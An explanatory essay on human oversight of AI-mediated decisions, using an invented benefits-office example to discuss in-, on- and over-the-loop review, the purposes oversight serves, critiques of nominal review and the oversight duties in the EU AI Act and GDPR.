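# Human oversight of AI-mediated decisions: what it is for and how to build it

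## What human oversight of an AI-mediated decision means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene when its output could cause harm. Welfare offices, banks, hospitals and employers use it as a safeguard when software helps make decisions about individuals, and the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. In its most common form, an AI system produces a recommendation and a person looks at it before it takes effect. How much protection this gives depends on what the person can see, how long they have, and what happens when they disagree.

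Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office must approve an AI system's recommendation to refuse a claim for housing support. The case is invented, but real offices have worked in much the same way. The system has already scored and sorted the week's claims by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, so this one arrives near the top of her queue with a red mark. The system has also condensed forty pages of bank statements, payslips and letters into six lines. According to one line, the claimant's income exceeded the limit in March. The summary omits the employer's explanation, in a letter on page 31, that the March payment covered three months of arrears. Below the summary is the recommendation to refuse, with one button that accepts it and another that opens a form asking for reasons.

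The caseworker has the power to grant the claim, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. If she accepts the recommendation, the file will record a human decision, even though the software had already settled the outcome by treating the arrears as ordinary income and leaving out the letter. She also cannot see how the ranking affects other claims, because those with low scores may never reach her.

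*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS, 2025) explains that a decision-support system's output already contains a series of intermediate decisions, because the system selects the data it treats as relevant and draws inferences from them. If a person accepts that output mainly because a system produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from Wagner (2019).

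Two of the EDPS examples come from welfare administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers could override the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Although Robodebt was a data-matching programme and hardly AI in the current sense, its staff were in the same position as the caseworker.

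Cases like these call for a broad definition. An AI-mediated decision is one that an AI system makes, recommends, or shapes by ranking options and summarising evidence. Under a narrower definition, the benefits office could truthfully report that its software makes no decisions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates four stages of such a decision: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the benefits office, these are the ineligibility score, the advice to refuse, the caseworker's acceptance of that advice, and the letter telling the claimant. The score can be inaccurate, the recommendation can rest on improper grounds, the caseworker can accept it by reflex, and the execution can be impossible to undo. The stages can also merge. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself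 the decision when a lender relies on it decisively.

Human oversight is assigned human activity that monitors an AI system and intervenes to reduce the harm it may do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written after a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, gives a similar definition. Oversight requires both the power to intervene and usable information on which to base an intervention. The reviewer is the person who checks an AI recommendation or action and may change it, here the caseworker. The decision subject is the person whom the decision concerns, here the claimant, who may not know that an AI system took part.

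### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight usually place the person in one of three positions relative to the automated process, or "the loop". The table applies these positions to the benefits office. Its last column gives a characteristic failure for each position, following *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

| Position | What the person does | In the benefits office | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
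|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | The caseworker accepts or rejects every recommended refusal | No refusal goes out | Approval turns into a reflex under high volume |
| On the loop | Watches, and can step in | Refusals go out by default while a supervisor follows them on a dashboard and can stop any of them | Every refusal goes out | Attention fades and alerts pile up |
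| Over the loop | Sets aims and reviews totals | A manager sets the criteria and examines refusal rates each month | Refusals go out under the existing criteria | Harm to an individual comes to light late |

The first two positions differ most clearly in the column on doing nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by cause and effect. A person in the loop is a "gate", because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", able to redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. According to the paper, older scales of automation treat this difference as just another small step. On one influential scale, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. In the benefits office, moving from level 5 to level 6 might take a single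 change in the settings. But on a day when the caseworker is ill, the system would leave the claims undecided at level 5 and refuse them all at level 6.

A mandatory sign-off does not ensure careful review. Baum and Laux count it as "in the loop" even when it has become routine, so the label covers both a caseworker who reads all forty pages of a file and one who clicks to approve it after four seconds. High volume makes quick approval more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical lender whose reviewer receives about three hundred proposals a day, which leaves just over a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift.

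Baum and Laux go on to argue that oversight in the legal sense is a corrective role outside the decision process, held by someone who is prepared and able to intervene. On their account, the caseworker who must approve every refusal is part of the decision process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of how interface design affects people who do oversight work, adopts the same view. This differs from ordinary usage, in which approving each decision is the strongest form of oversight. But it exposes a real weakness, because if the office counts the caseworker's signature as both the decision and the check on it, nobody checks the caseworker. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, and treat the overlap as a problem for designers to solve.

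Official definitions of "on the loop" do not agree either. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" for a supervisory role in which a person can take control when something unexpected happens. Its example is a driver who changes the route that a navigation system has planned. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "human-on-the-loop" for intervention during a system's design and monitoring of its operation, and "human-in-command" for a wider role that includes the power to decide not to use the system in a given situation. Baum and Laux place periodic review of logs and the setting of limits in advance under "on the loop". A promise of a human "on the loop" in a contract or policy therefore means little unless the document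 describes what that person will do.

The European Commission, in defining human-in-the-loop oversight, says that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company that PDPC describes, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, and a poor allocation does little harm, so it runs the allocation with no human in the loop and reviews the model's performance continuously. The stakes are higher when someone is refused housing support. An organisation can combine positions according to the stakes, requiring individual approval for the gravest decisions and monitoring the rest. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift towards the supervisory position as confidence grows. One of them,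 speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to a time when firms could "incrementally release the human".

### Three histories behind one phrase

The idea of a loop comes from engineering. In a control loop, a sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares it with a target, an actuator adjusts the process, and the sensor measures again. A pilot who holds an aircraft at a set altitude by hand is one component of such a loop. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the study of people and machines from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the second, engineers modelled the entire closed loop, including the human operator.

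Computers then took over the inner control loop, and the operator's job became supervising them. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, report on a workshop that the US National Research Council held in February 1983 to study this new role. They define supervisory control as people setting the initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it and adjusting it from time to time, while the computer closes the control loop through sensors and effectors. Their examples include power plants and modern aircraft. The person is there to keep a physical process safe and to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the operator needs more skill than average at that moment.

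The debate over autonomous weapons gave the phrase a second meaning. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. Weapons with a human in the loop select targets and use force only on a human command. Those with a human on the loop do so under an operator who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop do so without any human input. In this debate, the person's main function is to authorise the use of force, and whether a human gave the order can bear on whether that use was lawful. The problem of nominal supervision appeared early. In a briefing paper on the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) applied the term "fully autonomous" even to some weapons with a human technically on the loop, because supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop.

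The third meaning comes from machine learning. In active learning, a system selects the examples it is least certain about, a person labels them, and the system learns from the labels before selecting more. Developers of large language models also commonly train them on people's judgements of their output. These are genuine loops because the human response changes the system, but the person's role is to supply information. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humanwashing*, nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight.

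"Human in the loop" now covers all three. Baum and Laux note that the phrase can describe an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels, or a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find all three roles combined in the user of an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking many actions itself. The user has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, while the developer may use the same interactions to train the next model.

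The caseworker's click can serve the same three functions. It is the last chance to stop a wrongful refusal, it gives the refusal official authority, and if the office feeds its records back to the supplier, it becomes a training example that labels the refusal as correct. These functions require different things from her. If she clicks without reading, she still gives the refusal a kind of authority, but she prevents no errors, and the click is harmful as training data because it records agreement where she made no judgement. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which systems come to favour output that people approve easily. They present it as a potential danger and do not measure it.

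Wilson and colleagues would drop the "in the loop" metaphor for decision systems. They argue that a control loop returns to its starting point, whereas a decision normally does not flow back to the sources of information behind it. The benefits office supports their argument, because its caseworkers lack the steady feedback that "in the loop" suggests. A pilot who makes a mistake sees the altimeter move, but a caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal goes on to the next claim and may never learn of the error unless the claimant appeals.

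### What the person is there to secure

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that mentions a human to make a system look as good as possible. They recommend asking what effect the human has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of it. The EDPS similarly defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality, and as "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

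On this view, a person's presence is a means to something else. An office that assigns a caseworker to refusals has so far only used her time and made claimants wait. It still has to establish what her presence is supposed to achieve and whether this arrangement achieves it.

Human oversight has three main purposes. The first is accountability, which means that somebody can explain the refusal to the claimant, answer for it and put it right. The second is correction, which in the example means finding the letter on page 31. The third is preserving expertise, since an office whose staff no longer assess claims themselves may lose the knowledge it needs to judge whether the system assesses them well. An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. For example, a senior official who signs a thousand refusals a week gives claimants someone to hold responsible but will almost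 certainly miss the letter.

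## Deciding what the person is there to secure

Designers of human oversight should write down what the person is for before anyone chooses a screen layout or a staffing level, because different purposes call for people with different skills and powers. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, observes that policymakers who add a human rarely say what that human should accomplish. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether the person has improved the system or whether the rule requiring one has worked.

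In the benefits office, "a caseworker reviews every recommended refusal" describes an activity. A statement of purpose would be more like "The caseworker checks the income evidence behind every recommended refusal, so that no claimant loses housing support because the system misread a payment." Stating the purpose makes several design requirements clear. The caseworker needs the payslips and letters as well as the six-line summary, enough time to read them, and the power to grant the claim. The office also needs to count how many claimants still lose support because of a misread payment.

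### Nine roles and what they demand

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a person in an automated decision, and one person often fills several. The last column's entries for correction, justification and accountability come from their account of what those roles demand, and the other entries follow from what each role involves.

| Role | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
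| Correction | An investigator checks an automated finding of fraud | Evidence, skill, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive | Practised skill and immediate control |
| Justification | A judge explains the length of a sentence | Insight into how the result came about |
| Dignity | An official hears a claimant before deciding | Time and real attention to the claimant |
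| Accountability | A doctor answers for a treatment that software recommended | Authority, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | An agency appoints a reviewer to show that it has done something about automation | Only to be there |
| Friction | A trader must approve each trade in a high-speed market | To be slower than the machine |
| "Warm body" | A driver keeps a seat in an automated lorry | Only to be employed |
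| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result | Ability to translate between client and system |

Correction takes three forms: catching a plain mistake, fitting a sound general recommendation to an unusual case, and countering a bias. Plain mistakes went uncaught at Michigan's unemployment agency, where the MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when no reply came, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, as Crootof and colleagues recount. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still a serious problem. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure how much review helped.

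To fit a recommendation to the case, a person needs information that the system lacks. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is reasonable for nearly everyone. A doctor who knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. To counter bias, the reviewer must be less biased than the system on the point in question, which is harder to arrange.

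Justification instead requires the person to understand how the result came about well enough to give real reasons, but not to be able to change it. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals would make this harder. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend an outcome, and a human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes.

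Here speed conflicts with careful correction. In five minutes a referee can check that a draft reads well, but she cannot work through the record of a long hearing, so she cannot correct the ruling carefully or vouch for its reasons. Under the plan, the agency would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. These investigations could expose faults in the tool, but they also make it easier for a referee to sign than to disagree.

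Other roles can conflict too. The more freely a caseworker departs from recommendations to suit individuals, the less the office can promise to treat like cases alike. An employee can also be held accountable for a system she could not control, which makes her a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame. Crootof and colleagues also warn that professionals often defend their jobs by arguing that people are needed to correct errors. Protecting jobs may be a respectable aim, but presenting it as error correction obscures other remedies. If errors are the real concern, better software might address them, though the jobs would be lost.

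### Judging involvement by what it secures

Crootof and colleagues take no side on which decisions should involve people. A stricter position holds that human involvement is worth having only for what it secures. Every review takes time and gives someone a chance to overturn a correct recommendation. Presence alone cannot justify that, because a caseworker can be present and still approve refusals without reading the file.

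The two caseworkers differ in their effect on the decision, on the claimant's chance of getting an answer, or on what the office will be able to do next year. People can observe such effects, and another arrangement might produce them more cheaply or reliably, so the office has to compare the reviewer with the alternatives, including not using the system at all. Langford (2020) similarly argues that critics of automated public decisions should bring evidence and weigh machine failures against human ones.

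When the person is there to secure accountability, the arrangement succeeds if a claimant who asks why the office refused her gets the actual reasons from someone who can reverse the refusal, and gets redress if it was wrong. To test this, the office could pick fifty refusals at random and ask the person who signed each one to explain the outcome from the file. If most of them repeat the system's summary, or can't reopen a case they now think was mistaken, the arrangement doesn't provide accountability.

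A reviewer is not always necessary for this purpose. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly assured a customer that they could apply for a discount after travelling. The airline tried to disown the advice by treating the chatbot as responsible for itself, but a tribunal rejected this and the company had to answer for the chatbot's advice.

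Appeal is the main alternative. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of the systems themselves. An appeal brings in the person with the strongest motive to find the mistake, who in the benefits case also knows about the employer's letter. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises writing on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the affected person can question and reshape the decision.

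But appeals can help only the people who make them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that a right to human intervention leaves people to seek help after they have been harmed, that many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and that redress can be slow. An office that relies on appeals therefore also needs to check the refusals that nobody challenges, for example by auditing a random sample.

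If the reviewer is there to correct errors, she should prevent more harm than she adds. Comparing outcomes with and without her, on cases whose right answer is known, would show whether she does. If the results are no better with her, she isn't serving that purpose, however conscientious she is.

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, decided that an alert of five incoming American missiles was probably false. He was right. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* cautions against drawing too much from this single case. Nobody knows how often such systems correctly avoided a false alarm, and people might have contributed more by building a system that could tell clouds from missiles.

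Some errors also can't be detected from the material the reviewer is given. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Such a reference lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, just as a genuine one does, so even a careful reader can discover that it is fake only by searching the literature. Software can run that search on every reference. The caseworker who has only the six-line summary has the same problem, and the office would gain more by showing her the missing letter than by adding a second person to read the same summary.

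A person may also be there to preserve **expertise**. Accountability and correction concern the current claim, whereas keeping caseworkers able to assess claims may not help today's claimant. It protects the office's ability to correct the system later, when the rules change, the supplier withdraws the product, or the software begins to fail in a way that only someone who knows the work would notice. Like insurance, this can be worth paying for in years when it produces nothing, so it might be enough to justify a reviewer who adds nothing to this year's accuracy.

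Success would mean that staff can still assess claims well without the system. The case for using review to achieve this would be weaker if unaided skill held up equally well among staff who do no reviewing, or if it declined even among those who review every day. The second is plausible, because approving a recommendation is different from reaching a conclusion from a raw file. Regular unaided work on a sample of claims might preserve more skill than reviewing all of them. Where the software is more accurate than caseworkers, they can assess that sample in parallel with it, so that their practice doesn't affect anyone's housing.

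### A human decision for its own sake

Many people would reject this way of reasoning because they believe institutions owe people a human decision on serious matters, whatever the error rates.

The argument from dignity holds that refusing someone housing, or sending them to prison, passes judgement on them, and that only someone who can recognise them as a person can properly do that. Crootof and colleagues describe a worry in European legal thought that an automated decision reduces people to their "data shadow", the record that stands in for them. On this view, software that sorts claimants by their resemblance to earlier claimants would wrong them even if it sorted them perfectly, because it treats each one as an instance of a pattern.

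Reciprocity strengthens the argument. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend "role-reversible" judgement, in which those who judge could one day be in the position of those they judge. A human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and may be tried under it, whereas software has no liberty to lose. Better data would make the software's predictions more accurate, but it would not make the software a member of the community whose rules it applies.

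*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) adds that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the familiar complaint about flawed human judgement leaves out. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student has been caring for siblings, and extends the deadlines. This example supports both sides, though. The teacher's empathy matters partly because it produces a fairer result, and someone who cares only about results can value it for that reason.

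*The right to human decision* distinguishes three versions of such a right: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human, and to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. The African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of it. Shany (2023) examines whether it fits the pattern by which earlier human rights gained recognition in international law. Pope Leo XIV said on 30 October 2026 that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to human oversight (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

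*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is the best-known critique of such a right. Huq considers four possible grounds for it: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the concern that machine decisions may be poorly reasoned or insufficiently individual, and the concern that they may harm third parties. He concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He also doubts that there is a clear boundary between human and machine decisions. People choose the data and design the software, so a demand for a human decision is really a demand about when people take part. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public preference for human decisions may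 fade over time.

A defender of the dignity view can reply that the claim is about the relationship between the judge and the person judged, not about interests such as accuracy and participation. That reply is coherent, and evidence about error rates cannot refute it, but the defender still has to address cases in which the machine does better alone.

Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Judged by what it secured, the change looks like a mistake. Residents may have gained some control or confidence, but defenders of the change would have to show that this justified leaving defective pipes in the ground. Dignity gives them little support, since choosing where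 to dig does not involve judging anyone. Crootof and colleagues similarly think that dignity counts for little in decisions about sewer maintenance.

The two views lead to different conclusions when the decision is about a person. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human judge might be worth keeping even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, which they call "an immense if". Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits office's software alone would wrongly refuse 20 of every 1,000 eligible claimants, and that caseworkers who gave each file their full attention would wrongly refuse 40. Insisting on human decisions would then leave 20 more people without housing support, and it would be hard to justify this to them as a way of respecting them.

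Letting claimants choose would reduce the problem, because people can waive what others owe them if they know the error rates. The office could also have the software calculate income while a person hears the claimant and explains the outcome.

The results-based view also cannot easily explain what would be wrong with a convincing imitation of a caseworker if claimants felt just as respected by it and received equally good decisions and reasons. Many people would still feel that the office had cheated them. The dignity view is most persuasive where a decision assigns blame or weighs considerations that no rule can settle, and least persuasive on a factual question such as whether a March payment covered arrears. Even where it is most persuasive, it does not support nominal review, because a caseworker who signs off after four seconds has given the claimant no recognition.

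### When an oversight rule shelters a bad system

Requiring human oversight can also do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. He classifies 20 as restricting "solely" automated decisions, 14 as emphasising human discretion, and 7 as calling for meaningful human input. He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Second, if the human safeguard does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look acceptable and leaves the faults in place.

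Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it must not change any. Because judges kept their discretion, the court could set aside its doubts about the program without resolving them.

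Oversight rules can also shift blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had himself put the system's error rate at 96%. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the department's leaders and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the technology.

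His remedy is to make institutions show that oversight works before they rely on it. In the first of two stages, an agency writes a justification for using the algorithm at all. It must rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the software. For the rest, it asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Where discretion matters greatly and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. Where the decision needs little discretion and transparent tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make matters worse. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if evidence shows that it improves their decisions.

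If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must test them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's justification and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already handles surveillance technology this way. City departments must report on a proposed technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they expect people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

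The evidence is less one-sided than his conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he treats how far oversight can be improved as an open question. That strengthens the case for testing each arrangement separately. A more serious objection is to his default of leaving the decision to people when neither option has been tested. Unaided officials can also be biased or careless, so the demand for evidence should apply to them as well.

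Democratic theory gives a broader reason to place the burden of proof on the institution. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all guard against officials who fail or abuse their position. Legal scholarship on the EU's AI Act applies this idea to human oversight through six principles. The first is that oversight must itself be justified, preferably with tests, because overseers hold a kind of authority and may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The others are fixed terms for overseers, collective decisions, limits on the powers of each oversight body, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency.

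These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on pleasing a client, but it also leaves them with less experience of the system. Requiring two people to confirm a biometric identification guards against one of them being careless or corrupt, but two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement. Justification also has limits. People disagree about what counts as a fair allocation of housing support, although everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, and a report full of test results can make the disagreement about fairness look settled.

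### Whether people will always be needed

If involvement depends on what it secures, better software could remove the reason for it. Two papers from late 2026 consider what would remain.

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement is a permanent requirement for any AI system that serves human purposes. Their formal argument concerns a monitor that reads only a system's own record to check whether the system has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave identical records but the system drifted in only one, the monitor receives the same input both times, so it must return the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because telling the two runs apart requires information from outside it.

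That proof shows a need for outside information, which could come from a sensor or a database, and Li and colleagues accept that validated software can take over routine checking. They argue that the permanent human role is to authorise and revise a system's goals and standards. This claim depends on their premise that the system serves human purposes, which means that authority over those purposes must lead back to people or their institutions.

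*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) considers a task that AI performs and verifies more reliably without human help. The paper argues that people would still need to understand such work to form preferences, deliberate about shared priorities and satisfy their curiosity. Accountability is only one of its reasons for valuing that understanding. Its argument does not depend on permanent human authority over everything AI does, because future institutions may divide responsibilities differently. The paper illustrates its approach with two hypothetical cases and does not measure the approach's effects.

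In the benefits office, under the first argument, people would decide whether arrears count as income and change that rule if it works badly. Under the second, staff and claimants would understand the rule well enough to argue about it. Neither argument is a reason to keep a caseworker involved in every refusal once the software makes fewer mistakes without her.

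## Checking what the law requires of the person

The law can require an office to keep a person involved even if the office finds that its software does better alone. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for every high-risk system, and a provider cannot escape the high-risk label by adding a person. Data protection law in the EU and the UK instead has special rules for decisions taken without real human involvement, so an organisation avoids those rules if it can show that a person was involved. That gives it a reason to exaggerate what the person does, and courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as involvement.

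### The AI Act's duties for supplier and user

The AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. In the benefits office, the software supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer.

The provider's duties are in Article 14. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

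- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- bring the system safely to a halt.

The benefits office's screen has a button for overriding a refusal, which helps with the fourth item. But the screen omits the employer's letter, so the caseworker can hardly interpret the income figure correctly. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in one biometric case. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can stop refusals might be enough if the risks allow it.

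Article 14 only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. It sets no limit on how often they may act on that bias. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning and a page in the manual are enough, although people can know about a bias and still be influenced by it.

Under Article 26, deployers' central duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

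The "authority" requirement would rule out arrangements like those in the Polish job centres whose managers prohibited overrides. "Support" is less clear because Article 26 does not define it. If it includes enough time to read the file, many existing review desks do not meet the requirement.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, allows the two to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest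 or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes much of the rule's protection.

### A human reviewer does not lower the risk class

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) conclude that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change the system's purpose.

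Under the draft, evidence about people's involvement has one limited use. It can help a provider show that a listed system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already completed. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exemption. A supplier also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its product into modules. If the benefits office's ranking, summary and recommendation together materially influence decisions on claims, the draft treats them as one high-risk system, even though the summary might look preparatory on its own. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the final version may differ.

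### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force later that month.

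For systems already in use, the transitional rule matters more than either date. If a private lender starts using a scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the system's design changes significantly after those duties take effect. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, so the benefits office could lawfully run its existing software for more than three years without meeting Article 26.

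The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This does not relax Article 26, so a caseworker assigned to oversee a high-risk system will still need the competence and training to do so.

The Act's technical standards are also late. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is hard to standardise because conventional compliance tests do not easily show whether overseers understand a system's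 limits or stay alert to their own over-reliance. The paper notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 will also require some deployers to assess in writing how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe their human oversight arrangements in the assessment. The duty covers public bodies, lenders that score individuals' credit and certain others. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

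### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so for most organisations it is the more pressing test. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

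Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the word, which would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having someone press a button. Under the guidelines, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

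In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency called SCHUFA supplied a score to a bank, which refused a loan. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the decision was the bank's. That would have left the applicant without an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked either. The Court of Justice avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

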